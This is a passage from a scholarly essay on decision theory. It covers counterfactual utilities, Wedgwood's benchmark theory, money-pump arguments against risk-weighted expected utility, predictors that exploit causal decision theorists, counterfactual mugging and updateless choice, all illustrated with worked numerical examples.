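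In the common-ratio problem, the second pair of lotteries is usually described as the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs. If outcomes are enlarged to include what the other lottery would have paid, winning nothing when it would have paid 3,000 dollars differs from winning nothing when it would have paid nothing too. The two options in the second pair then no longer contain a common part, so independence doesn't link the two choices.

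A similar move makes the cycle of dice bets consistent with transitivity by treating "A, when B was the alternative" and "A, when F was the alternative" as different objects of preference. A person can then prefer the first to "B, when A was the alternative" without conflict. Yet she still pays six cents to end up with the bet she started with. Koch and colleagues show that always scoring the bets against the same full list of options restores transitivity between the bets themselves, but the ranking of two options may then depend on a third that isn't on offer. Their theorem proves that a person's attitudes to enlarged outcomes can be coherent, but she can still lose money on trades if she scores each pair on its own.

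Pettigrew defended the Allais choices in a similar way, by giving utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act. The axioms still rule out some methods when outcomes are enlarged like this, although one might worry that they become too easy to satisfy. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil proposed first working out the chance of survival under each option, then applying the counterfactual utility to those chances. Koch and colleagues prove that this method can violate independence even with enlarged outcomes. The method is also ambiguous, because two formulas that agree whenever each patient definitely lives or dies can give opposite advice when applied to probabilities.

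Gelman and Mikhaeil made their proposal because of an example involving Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose she gets 1 unit of utility if she takes the first gun and survives when the second would have killed her, and half a unit if she takes the second and survives when the first would have killed her. If the two results are independent, the first gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second scores ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. So she should take the more dangerous gun, which seems absurd.

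Koch and colleagues reply that the same kind of choice can make sense in another setting with the same numbers. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Suppose the rate of new arrests before trial is 1/6 after release and 1/7 after bail. If the results under the two options are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. An ordinary utility function can also rank the dangerous gun higher, for example if it assigns a large disutility to using the safer one.

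That seems a fair answer to the charge that the scoring rule is absurd in itself, but the judge's decision still depends on an assumption she can't test. With these utilities, bail is better if it causes new arrests for fewer than one person in 42, but the two arrest rates are consistent with any figure from zero to one in seven.

Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call the whole approach "dangerously misguided", and Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud object that it relies on groups of patients whose existence nobody can verify. One class of counterfactual utilities, the *additive* ones, avoids the problem of evidence. They score each possible result separately and add the scores, so only the survival rates matter. Koch and colleagues characterise them with an axiom under which the doctor doesn't care how the results pair up. With only two options, however, an additive rule always gives the same advice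 as some ordinary utility function. A doctor deciding whether to treat therefore can't use trial results alone to give extra weight to the patients she kills. With three or more options, additive rules can give advice that no ordinary utility function would.

Koch and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that statisticians should work out which decision is best given someone's utilities and leave the choice of utilities to that person. This answers a critic who dislikes counterfactual utilities, but not one who denies that there is any fact about whether a dead patient would have lived if treated differently. Their theorem applies whether a patient's results are fixed or partly random, but it requires a probability for each combination of results. If survival depends on chance events that never took place, it is unclear what would make one set of probabilities correct.

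### Benchmark theory

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood uses comparisons of this kind to find a middle way between EDT and CDT. The title refers to the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who tells Frodo that people can't choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. Wedgwood concludes that an agent should compare her options within each state that is beyond her control, and that whether one such state is nicer than another shouldn't affect her choice.

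His *benchmark theory* takes its probabilities from EDT. It scores an act $a$ by

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,[u(a,s) - b(s)]$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of state $s$ given that the agent does $a$, and $b(s)$ is a benchmark for that state. When there are two options, the benchmark is the average of their utilities in the state.

In Newcomb's problem, if the opaque box is full, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so the benchmark is $1,000,500. If it is empty, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so the benchmark is $500. In both states, taking one box scores −500 and taking both scores +500. The agent therefore takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is, and so makes the causalist's choice even though she uses an evidentialist's probabilities.

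This result depends on using "full" and "empty" as the states. If we use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", the benchmark is 500,500 dollars in both states. Taking one box then scores better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, exactly as under EDT. Wedgwood rules out these states because the agent can affect whether the prediction was right. So his theory still depends on what the agent's act can affect, but it uses that information in the scoring.

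Benchmarks make no difference to a causalist who ranks acts by their average value. She gives each state the same probability whichever act she considers, so subtracting a benchmark lowers every act's score by the same amount. The two theories disagree about cases such as the psychopath button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, not pressing is worth 0, and he is certain that all and only psychopaths press. If he presses, he is a psychopath, and pressing falls 45 below the benchmark for that state. If he doesn't press, he isn't one, and not pressing falls only 5 below the benchmark for that state. So he doesn't press, which is the verdict Wedgwood wanted.

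*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* changes one number in this case. If killing all psychopaths is worth 100 to Paul when he isn't one, then not pressing falls 50 below the benchmark, while pressing still falls only 45 below. According to Benchmark Theory, he should now press, although he is certain it will kill him. It is hard to see why this change should matter if the reason not to press was that pressing is virtually sure to be fatal.

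Wedgwood gives another case where many philosophers disagree with his theory. An agent must take the left or the right of two boxes. If a reliable predictor expected her to take the left box, it put 100 dollars in that box and 120 in the right one. If it expected her to take the right box, it put 500 in that box and 1,000 in the left one. Benchmark theory favours the left box, because taking it falls 10 below the benchmark, while taking the right box falls 250 below. She will almost certainly leave with 100 dollars, when she could have expected 500 from the right box. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, because taking the right box would be a way of giving herself good news about what the predictor did.

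With more than two options, the benchmark depends on which options we count. Suppose Paul has a third option that is worth −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't, and that choosing it would give him no evidence about whether he is one. Averaging over all three options lowers the benchmarks to −100 and 0. Pressing now scores +10 and not pressing scores 0, so under the original theory he should press because of an option that is worse than doing nothing in both states.

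Wedgwood suggests leaving out any option that another dominates, and any that the agent is virtually certain she won't choose. But as the critical essay reports, Briggs pointed out that the third option doesn't have to be dominated. We can add a state of negligible probability in which the third option is the best of the three, and that option will still reverse the verdict. We also can't assume that the agent is sure she will avoid every bad option.

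The same essay asks why the theory needs a separate rule against dominated options at all. Suppose you can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin in another room will choose as you do. You receive the following amounts:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| You press red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| You press green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
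| You press neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Pressing neither button always pays 60 dollars, and pressing green always pays less. But if you choose as your twin does, pressing red falls 35 below its benchmark, pressing green 30 below and pressing neither 40 below, so benchmark theory favours green unless you first remove that option. By our arithmetic, removing green doesn't solve the problem. Pressing red then falls 27.50 below its benchmark and pressing neither falls 70 below, so benchmark theory favours red, even though you expect only 5 dollars from pressing red and would get 60 for certain from pressing neither.

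Briggs raises a more general objection in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (2010). Wedgwood describes it as treating each option as both a candidate and a voter. Option A "votes" for one option over another if the first would look better on the supposition that you take A. One can then prove something like Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Wedgwood answers by rejecting one of those conditions, that an option should win when every voter prefers it. In his view, an option should be judged only by how well it does on the supposition that you take it. A drawback of this reply is that in the case of the twins, all three options vote for pressing neither over pressing green, and it is hard to see why you should ignore them.

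Like regret theory, benchmark theory can produce cycles. Wedgwood gives an example with three boxes where, in pairwise choices, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. He doesn't see this as a problem, because an agent who can choose only A or B is in a different situation from one who can also choose C. Nobody is in both situations at once, and an agent needs to rank only the options she has in order to decide. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* accepts this point but argues that in particular cases an extra option clearly shouldn't matter. We agree, because a bad option that Paul has no reason to take gives him no reason to press a button that will kill him.

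### Wanting to make a difference

People who give to charity or choose a career often want to make a difference themselves. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill discuss how this wish can conflict with wanting the world to go as well as possible. A person with this wish compares each outcome with what would have happened if she had done nothing.

A risk-neutral causalist ranks her options the same way whether she scores all the lives saved or only those she adds, because to get the second score she subtracts the same number from every option in each state. A cautious causalist can choose differently depending on which she scores, as she could when a stranger on another planet was also gambling with lives.

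Suppose a storm will hit either the north or the south coast, with equal probability. Another crew will save one person if it hits the north and nobody if it hits the south. Our rescuer can either save one more person wherever the storm hits, or wait on the south coast and save three people if it hits there and nobody if it doesn't.

| | Storm hits north | Storm hits south |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved without her | 1 | 0 |
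| Total if she helps on either coast | 2 | 1 |
| Total if she waits in the south | 1 | 3 |

If she applies $r(p) = p^2$ to the difference she makes, helping on either coast scores 1 and waiting in the south scores 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so she chooses the first. But waiting in the south gives an even chance of one or three survivors in total, while the other option gives an even chance of one or two. Waiting therefore stochastically dominates, so even a very cautious person should prefer it if she cares about the total. By avoiding the risk of achieving nothing herself, the rescuer gives up a chance of a third survivor without improving the worst case.

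Her choice of the sure rescue also doesn't depend on the extra life. If she could save only two people in the south, both options would give an even chance of one or two survivors in total, and she would still insist on the option that guaranteed she would rescue someone herself.

The loss can be larger when many people think this way. A hundred cautious rescuers who each scored the total number of lives saved would want the group to gamble on saving three people each, as we saw with Wilkinson's argument. If each instead applies $r(p) = p^2$ to her own contribution, she plays safe to be sure of saving someone herself, and the group saves 100 people when gambling would have saved 150 on average.

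## Allais's choice made in two stages

In Allais's first pair of options, a person chooses a lottery before anyone draws a ticket. Suppose instead that the draw comes first and she learns only whether the ticket's number is from 1 to 89. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it is one of the other eleven, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

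Before the draw she can plan to take the million or plan to gamble. The first plan gives her 1 million on every ticket, like option A, and the second has the same probabilities as option B. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and $r(p) = p^2$, the plans score 1 and 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if the ticket turns out to be one of the last eleven, the million still scores 1 and the gamble scores 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.653, so she now wants to gamble.

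Her utilities and her risk function are the same at both times, but under REU the value of part of a gamble depends on the rest. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of winning 5 million, with a weight of only 0.01. After the draw, the chance is 91% and its weight is 0.83.

If tickets 1–89 pay nothing, as in options C and D, she plans to gamble (0.02 against 0.0121) and still wants to when the time comes. But anyone with Allais's pattern prefers different plans in the two versions, even though the later choice is the same in both. So unless she is indifferent at the later choice, her plan conflicts with her later preference in at least one version.

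### What she may expect of herself

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that is best by her present preferences, without asking whether she will keep to it. She plans to take the million but gambles when the time comes. Suppose she starts with the right to the gamble if one of the last eleven tickets is drawn. Before the draw, she would give up 0.005 units of utility to exchange that right for the million, since A is better than B by 0.0099. If one of those tickets is drawn, she gives up another 0.005 to get the gamble back. Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up worse off than if she had never traded.

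A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and treats it as settled, so she works backwards from the last choice. Since she knows she would gamble, the two-stage problem is worth only 0.9901 to her. Without the gamble, she would get 1 million whatever the ticket, which is worth 1. She will therefore pay up to 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099 units to have the gamble removed from the later choice, even though she could decline it. That is 9,900 dollars if each dollar of her first million is worth the same to her.

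Edward McClennen defended a third approach, *resolute* choice. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out. If ticket 95 comes up, she takes the million, although she would gamble if she faced the same choice without a plan. She is certain to get the million without paying anyone.

### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived the independence axiom from two conditions on sequences of choices. As the essay *On The Independence Axiom* states them, *dynamic consistency* requires a person to do later what she planned to do, and *consequentialism* requires each of her choices to depend only on what is still possible when she makes it. This consequentialism is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name.

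Under consequentialism, she makes the same choice on tickets 90–100 whether tickets 1–89 would have paid a million or nothing. Under dynamic consistency, that choice is the one she planned, so she makes the same plan in both versions of the two-stage problem. Under the reduction condition, each plan is as good as the matching one-stage option, so she prefers either A and C or B and D.

A person who violates independence therefore has to give up one of these conditions. Naive and sophisticated choosers don't carry out the plan that looked best before the draw. Resolute choosers do, but they let a later choice depend on what might have happened.

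The theorem does not show that everyone who violates independence can be exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* correctly makes this point about resolute choosers. The essay also claims that sophisticated choosers are immune, since they never make a plan they will abandon. That is harder to accept, because the sophisticated chooser pays for a million dollars she could have had for free.

### A money pump that works on people who look ahead

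A *money-pump argument* is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational by describing a series of offers that would lead anyone with those preferences to lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility. He requires the victim to know every offer in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. The person who traded dice bets in a circle could have protected herself by looking ahead to the last trade. Gustafsson's argument for independence is meant to work even against people who look ahead.

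In Allais's problem, the person starts with 1 million on every ticket. A trader offers to leave her alone for a fee of 0.005 units. If she refuses and the ticket is one of the last eleven, he will offer to swap her million for the gamble. She knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay the fee amounts to option B. Paying scores 0.995 and refusing scores 0.9901, so she pays. Whatever the ticket, she ends up with less than if she had turned down both offers.

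This version assumes that she prefers the gamble at the later choice, but a second pump needs only Allais's pattern. She gets option C if a fair coin lands heads and option B if it lands tails. After the toss, but before anyone draws a ticket, she can pay 0.006 to swap C for D or B for A. She would accept either swap, because D is better than C by 0.0079 and A is better than B by 0.0099. But a coin toss between D and A gives the same overall chances as one between C and B: 5% for 5 million, 50% for 1 million and 45% for nothing. Judged before the toss, the swaps only add a fee. So if she can pay 0.003 beforehand to prevent them, she does, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

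She needs only a mild form of dominance to prefer the smaller fee, and Buchak accepts it. Gustafsson's assumptions about time are more disputable. He assumes that a rational person works backwards from her later choices, and that what is rational at any point depends only on what she can still reach. The second assumption is close to Hammond's consequentialism. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to pay for nothing in some possible situation, however unlikely that situation is.

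### Replies from resolute choosers

A resolute chooser refuses the trader's first offer, refuses a second if he makes one, and keeps her million. Gustafsson replies that it is hard to say what she is doing when she refuses the second offer.

Perhaps she prefers the gamble but takes the million anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about, including any value she sees in keeping to plans. The plan was worth adopting because it saved her a fee, but by the time ticket 95 comes up, there is no fee left to save.

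She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants to gamble. Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument, since she has had to give up the preferences he was criticising. Or adopting the plan might make her unable to gamble. But then she had a way of binding herself that the description of the problem left out, and a trader could make it expensive to use.

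A subtler reply draws on Machina's example of the mother with one treat. Before she tosses a coin, she is equally happy for either child to win, but once it has landed she prefers to give the treat to the winner. Machina concluded that risks a person has already run can properly affect what she does next. Gustafsson answers that fairness should count as part of the outcome. The person with ticket 95 has no comparable reason to care about the 89 tickets that did not come up.

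A follower of REU could say that she has never stopped judging the whole gamble. The million on ticket 95 completes a guarantee that she had reason to want, and after the draw she still ranks the completed guarantee above the alternative, 1 against 0.9901. This is coherent, and Gustafsson's argument rules it out only by assuming that the past is irrelevant. The drawback appears when a second person with the same attitudes faces the last eleven tickets without having been through the first draw. The second person gambles and the resolute chooser doesn't, though both have the same options and the same information about what will happen.

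The resolute chooser also has to decide what the whole gamble includes. If it includes her whole life, she faces Thoma's objection that her caution will rarely show in her choices.

Deciding where the gamble ends is no easier, because the value of a million dollars is itself uncertain. The winner might use it to buy a house beside a lifelong friend or one with lead in the soil. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, reports that Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg replaced each of Allais's prizes with a bell curve centred on its old utility. If the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form $p^x$ produces Allais's pattern. At 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 produce it, but a standard deviation that small means the person is almost perfectly certain that the million would improve her life.

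Buchak answers that large sums mainly protect people from bad outcomes, so the curves should be lopsided. With suitable curves and $r(p) = p^2$, Allais's pattern persists for standard deviations of up to 0.17, provided that 5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as 1 million. She adds that people considering Allais's problem treat the prizes as final. That is a fair reading of a thought experiment, but a resolute person making real decisions can't stipulate that the uncertainty ends with the prizes.

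### Which strategies are available

Briggs's complaint about dominated strategies concerns someone who turns down a benefit. In Allais's problem, suppose a sophisticated person choosing between A and B is offered a bonus of 0.005 units to learn first whether the ticket is one of the last eleven. She knows that if she agrees, she will take the gamble if it is, so agreeing scores 0.9901 + 0.005 = 0.9951. Refusing and then taking A scores 1, so she turns down free information and a bonus, much as the evidentialist in Newcomb's problem would pay not to see inside the box.

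She could have agreed, collected the bonus and taken the million whichever ticket was drawn, for a total of 1.005 million. This strategy does better than hers on every ticket. Briggs concludes that she has chosen something worse by her own standards.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when another available one does better in every state, but denies that the better strategy was available in this case. When a person decides whether to accept the bonus, she can't also decide what she will do after the draw. Buchak connects this to two views of what an agent is. The first, which supports sophisticated choice, treats a person as a series of selves. Each self makes only her own choices and can influence later selves only as she might influence other people, for example by changing their incentives. The second, which supports resolute choice, treats the agent as the whole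 person, who can choose a course of action that lasts through time. A resolute person accepts the bonus and takes the million.

Briggs's criticism assumes that the person can't control her later choices when she works backwards, but can control them when we judge the result. Buchak thinks these assumptions shouldn't be combined. If the person's earlier and later selves each control only their own choice, the case resembles a game in which two players each do the best they can given what the other does, and both end up worse off than they might have been. That is unfortunate, but neither player has made a mistake. Buchak accepts that anyone who combines sophisticated choice with a ban on such losses has to reject REU.

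Gustafsson's pump has the same structure. He predicts that the person will pay by holding her later choice fixed at what she would prefer. He then argues that she has paid for nothing, because she could have declined the gamble. A defender of the pump can reply that both claims are true, since she would take the gamble and nobody would have forced her to.

The comparison with two players also supports REU less than it seems to. Stefánsson's herders want different things, since each cares about his own animals, whereas the two selves in Allais's problem want the same money for the same person, agree about the odds and have the same attitude to risk. If two expected-utility maximisers had that much in common, the earlier one would never pay to take an option away from the later one in a problem like this. The two selves who follow REU disagree only because one of them knows more about the ticket.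 That seems to us a real drawback of the theory, though it does not show that either self is irrational.

### The Single Choice Principle

Brian Weatherson argues against Buchak's risk functions without using any trades. His *Single Choice Principle* applies when a person has only one real choice to make, as in the two-stage problem without a fee. If it is rational for her to decide in advance to take an option when she reaches that choice, then taking it must be rational when she gets there. The idea is that "What should I do if it's one of the last eleven tickets?" and "It's one of the last eleven; what should I do?" are the same question.

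Weatherson argues that the principle forces $r(p) = p$. Comparing two simple cases shows why. In both, a person has probability $p$ of reaching a choice between a sure utility of $s$ and a gamble that gives utility 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. At the time of the choice, the two options are equally good if $s = r(q)$.

Suppose that she gets 0 if she never reaches the choice. The plans then score $r(p)\,s$ and $r(pq)$, so they are equally good beforehand only if

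$$r(pq) = r(p)\,r(q)$$

Among functions that rise all the way from 0 to 1, only powers of $p$ satisfy this for every $p$ and $q$. This is why $r(p) = p^2$ produced no conflict when tickets 1–89 paid nothing.

Now suppose that she gets 1 if she never reaches the choice. The plans score $s + (1-s)\,r(1-p)$ and $r(1-p+pq)$, and the requirement becomes

$$1 - r(1-p+pq) = \bigl(1-r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(1-r(q)\bigr)$$

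With $r(p) = p^2$ and both probabilities equal to one half, the left side is 7/16 and the right side is 9/16. The first power, which gives ordinary expected utility, is the only power that always satisfies both equations.

Someone who believes in global properties can reply that a plan and what remains of it later are different objects. Beforehand she judges a whole gamble, and part of its value lies in what she gets if she never reaches the choice. When she reaches the choice, only a fragment of the gamble is left, and she has no reason to expect the best plan for the whole to contain the best choice for the fragment. Weatherson accepts that breaking his principle leads to no sure loss, so his objection is that she is inconsistent, which this reply denies. We think the principle is a very clear statement of the case against REU, but someone not already inclined to judge fragments on their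 own would have little reason to accept it.

Weatherson also uses the principle, with further assumptions, to argue for a form of CDT that requires rational choices to be ratifiable. A claim about planning can therefore limit both how a person scores gambles and which gambles she matches with her acts.

### A causalist who pays to avoid her own choice

Maximising expected utility does not by itself protect a person from exploitation. Gustafsson considers an endless series of trades. Each trade gives a person more money, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and make an extra payment. If she wants more money at each step, it seems she will accept every trade and end up with a loss. Gustafsson shows that someone who looks ahead can't be rationally required to accept every trade, though the problem is harder when there is a predictor.

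*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes, each priced at 1 dollar. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict. A purchased box therefore holds 3 dollars only 25% of the time, so it returns 75 cents on average and the buyer loses 25 cents.

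A causalist who scores gambles by their average buys a box anyway. At least one box is full whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer must think one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50 to her, more than its price.

Suppose the sale happens on Tuesday, and the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causalist knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday she can only predict that choice. She expects to lose 25 cents on the purchase, so she pays 20 to avoid it. She loses money for certain, though she could have refused the offer and bought nothing on Tuesday, as an evidentialist would. But an evidentialist who expected to become a causalist by Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

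The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer with the high accuracy that a causalist might say is impossible. If she correctly guesses which box the buyer will take 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other box and still make a profit, because the box the buyer takes contains about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer who could choose by tossing a coin would make money on average, but the seller can prevent this by emptying both boxes whenever she sees a coin.

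Schwarz gives a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. Oesterheld and Conitzer score the boxes using the buyer's beliefs before she makes up her mind. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option has to be best according to her beliefs when she chooses it. As soon as she settles on one box, she expects the money to be in the other, so she can't rationally buy either box. She also can't rationally decline to buy, because she would then expect both boxes to be full. She should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

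If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. Either way, CDT doesn't recommend a sure loss. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer can't be unpredictable, so Schwarz's theory may give her no advice on Tuesday.

Caution does little to protect her. By our arithmetic, a causalist with $r(p) = p^2$ refuses a box unless she is at least 58% sure that it is full. But as she leans towards buying nothing, she becomes more confident that both boxes are full. If the seller's two possible mistakes are equally likely, the kind of deliberation Solomon describes leaves her only about 5% confident that she will buy nothing. She expects this on Monday and would pay about 80 cents to cancel the sale, because caution makes the likely loss look worse.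 Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different kind of pessimist, who has no settled probabilities and judges each box by the least favourable ones that she takes seriously. This pessimist buys nothing, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The causalist could also become resolute and do on Tuesday what she would have committed herself to on Monday. She would then avoid paying 20 cents for nothing, but if the sale has only one stage, she has no earlier plan to follow. Her choices would also depend on trivial events. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If Thursday's decision counts as the start of the problem, she should take one box, because a commitment made then could have influenced the scan, but she should take both if she was never offered a peppermint.

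Gallow describes a case in which the losing choice is stable. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay 60 dollars to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, 100 dollars in the one after it, and a debt of 100 dollars in the one before it. If she expects to keep her box, she thinks it is empty and the next one holds 100 dollars. If she expects to swap, she thinks her box holds the debt and the next one is empty, so the next one is again worth 100 dollars more. Under CDT, she therefore pays to swap whichever box she has, and if the predictor is infallible, she loses 60 dollars.

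Gallow calls this a conflict between a person's different selves, like the herders' conflict over their pasture. Schwarz objects that both selves care only about her total winnings. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts the debt in the first box of people who will swap and nothing in the first box of people who won't. In *Frustration and Delay*, a causalist turns down a free 1,000 dollars that comes with the right to choose between two boxes five minutes later. She can foresee that refusing will leave her 1,000 dollars poorer and no better off in any other way.

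Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that it would be odd to accept arguments from sure losses when they support expected utility but reject them when they support anything more. A causalist who says on Monday that Tuesday's choice isn't hers to make is giving Buchak's reply to Briggs. If she accepts that reply, she can't use Gustafsson's money pump against followers of REU. If she doesn't, she has the same reason to stop buying boxes as they have to give up their risk functions.

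If the causalist replies that the cases differ, the clearest difference counts against her. In Allais's problem, the draw gives the person new information by ruling out 89 tickets. Nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already filled the boxes. The causalist changes her mind only because on Monday she treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict, and on Tuesday as something to decide. Hammond's conditions, Gustafsson's pumps and Weatherson's principle all rely on some view about when a person may treat her own choice in each of these ways, so no one can use them to support a scoring rule without first taking a side on what she should suppose.

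## A payment demanded after a lost coin toss

The causalist with the two boxes could see on Monday that Tuesday's sale was coming, but the person in Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) hears of the deal only after she has lost the coin toss it depends on. A predictor that is never wrong and never lies tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for 100 dollars. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her 10,000 dollars, but only if it expected her to pay on tails.

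Before the toss, someone who would pay could expect ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars on average, and someone who would refuse could expect nothing. Someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if she refused, which would make paying cheaper than refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn about the deal and the result at the same time. He also specifies that she will never meet the predictor again. According to a comment under his post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar problem of Korff's in 2007.

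LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted the problem, has a short entry reporting Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if such predictors were a regular part of life. Repeated offers are an easier case than a single one, because paying now could earn her 10,000 dollars next time. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* suggests that even CDT would recommend paying if the offers were repeated.

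### Scoring before and after the toss

Once the coin has landed tails, the agent loses 100 dollars if she pays and nothing if she refuses. No gamble remains, so every scoring rule that prefers more money favours refusing. Changing the supposition rule doesn't make paying the better choice either. According to the wiki, she should refuse under both CDT and EDT. Under FDT, the prediction varies with her decision, but it affects her winnings only if the coin landed heads, and she knows that it didn't.

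Judged from before the toss, paying is a gamble. If utility equals dollars, its REU is −100 + 10,100 × $r(½)$, so she pays if $r(½)$ is above about 0.0099. A person with $r(p) = p^6$ pays, and one with $r(p) = p^7$ refuses.

Ordinary caution matters when the prize is smaller. Suppose the predictor would have paid 150 dollars on heads instead of 10,000. This version is ours, and we calculated the scores below. Refusing scores 0 throughout the table, and we calculate the geometric mean assuming that she owns 1,000 dollars.

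| Scoring rule | Paying, judged before the toss, prize 10,000 | Paying, judged before the toss, prize 150 | Paying, judged after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4,950 | 25 | −100 |
| Geometric mean | 2,146 | 17 | −100 |
| REU, $r(p) = p^2$ | 2,425 | −37.50 | −100 |
| Worst case | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With the smaller prize, a person who goes by the average pays and one who uses REU with $r(p) = p^2$ refuses, although both judge the deal from before the toss. The cautious REU user would pay if the prize were more than 300 dollars, but someone who judges the deal after tails refuses however large the prize was.

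### Choosing a policy

A *policy* specifies what to do after each possible observation. In *updateless* choice, a person picks the policy that is best as judged from before a given observation, and follows it afterward. She knows how the coin landed and can act differently on heads and tails, but she doesn't use that knowledge to rescore the policy. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind later in 2009, and according to the wiki, it recommends paying.

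A resolute chooser also sticks to what looked best earlier, but she does so because she made a plan. The person facing the predictor never made a plan, so if she pays, she does so because of one she would have made.

Judging the act from before the toss isn't enough to justify paying, because the result also depends on the supposition rule. If she takes that earlier standpoint but, like a causalist, treats the prediction as fixed whatever she does on tails, paying lowers her average winnings by 50 dollars, however likely she thinks it is that the predictor expected her to pay. She can credit paying with the gamble worth 4,950 dollars only if she supposes that the prediction varies with her policy, as EDT and FDT allow. A causalist would agree to pay if she could commit herself before the prediction, since her commitment would then cause the prediction.

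A person can pay and still rank policies by expected utility. Paying can look like a violation of the independence axiom, because refusing is better on tails alone, but the policy of paying is better when we add an even chance of heads. The axiom, though, requires us to mix both options with the same third gamble. Here the gambles differ, because heads is worth 10,000 dollars to someone who would pay and nothing to someone who wouldn't.

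She also has to decide from which earlier point to judge her policy. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, that gives 10,000 dollars to people who would have refused to pay the first one. Let $p$ be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Nesov's predictor. Judged from before either meeting, paying is worth 4,950(1 − $p$) dollars on average and refusing is worth 10,000$p$ dollars, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. If she judges from after she has met the first predictor but before its toss, No-mega is irrelevant and she pays. The advice to be updateless is therefore indefinite until we choose one of these points, and it is hard to see why she should ignore the result of the toss but still consider which predictor she met.

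### Copies in identical rooms

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai had already asked whether independence applies to every kind of uncertainty. The axiom seems reasonable when a person doesn't know which possible world is actual. Only one world is actual, so what would happen in the others shouldn't affect what she wants in that one. But she may be unsure who, where or when she is within a single world, which philosophers call *indexical* uncertainty. In that case the possibilities are all real, and what happens in one can affect what she wants in another.

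In his example, someone copies a woman while she sleeps, and she and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives her vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both women want at least one of them to get an effective vaccine, so each presses C.

Suppose that exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be it. If both women press A, or both press B, the chance that someone is protected is one half. If both press C, someone is certain to be protected. Yet pressing C gives each woman an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B, which seem equally good. Independence appears to imply that this mixture is no better than either vaccine.

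The problem is treating "I get vaccine A" as an outcome. It has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the other woman gets. If we use outcomes that cover both women, such as "we both get vaccine A", expected utility favours C. But these outcomes are the same whichever woman she is, so the probability that she is the original plays no role. Wei Dai concluded that such probabilities would need a new meaning in an extended decision theory. This seems right to us, but it is a narrower claim than saying that independence fails. The axiom still holds for gambles over whole worlds, though "the chance that I am the original" can't be one of the probabilities in those gambles.

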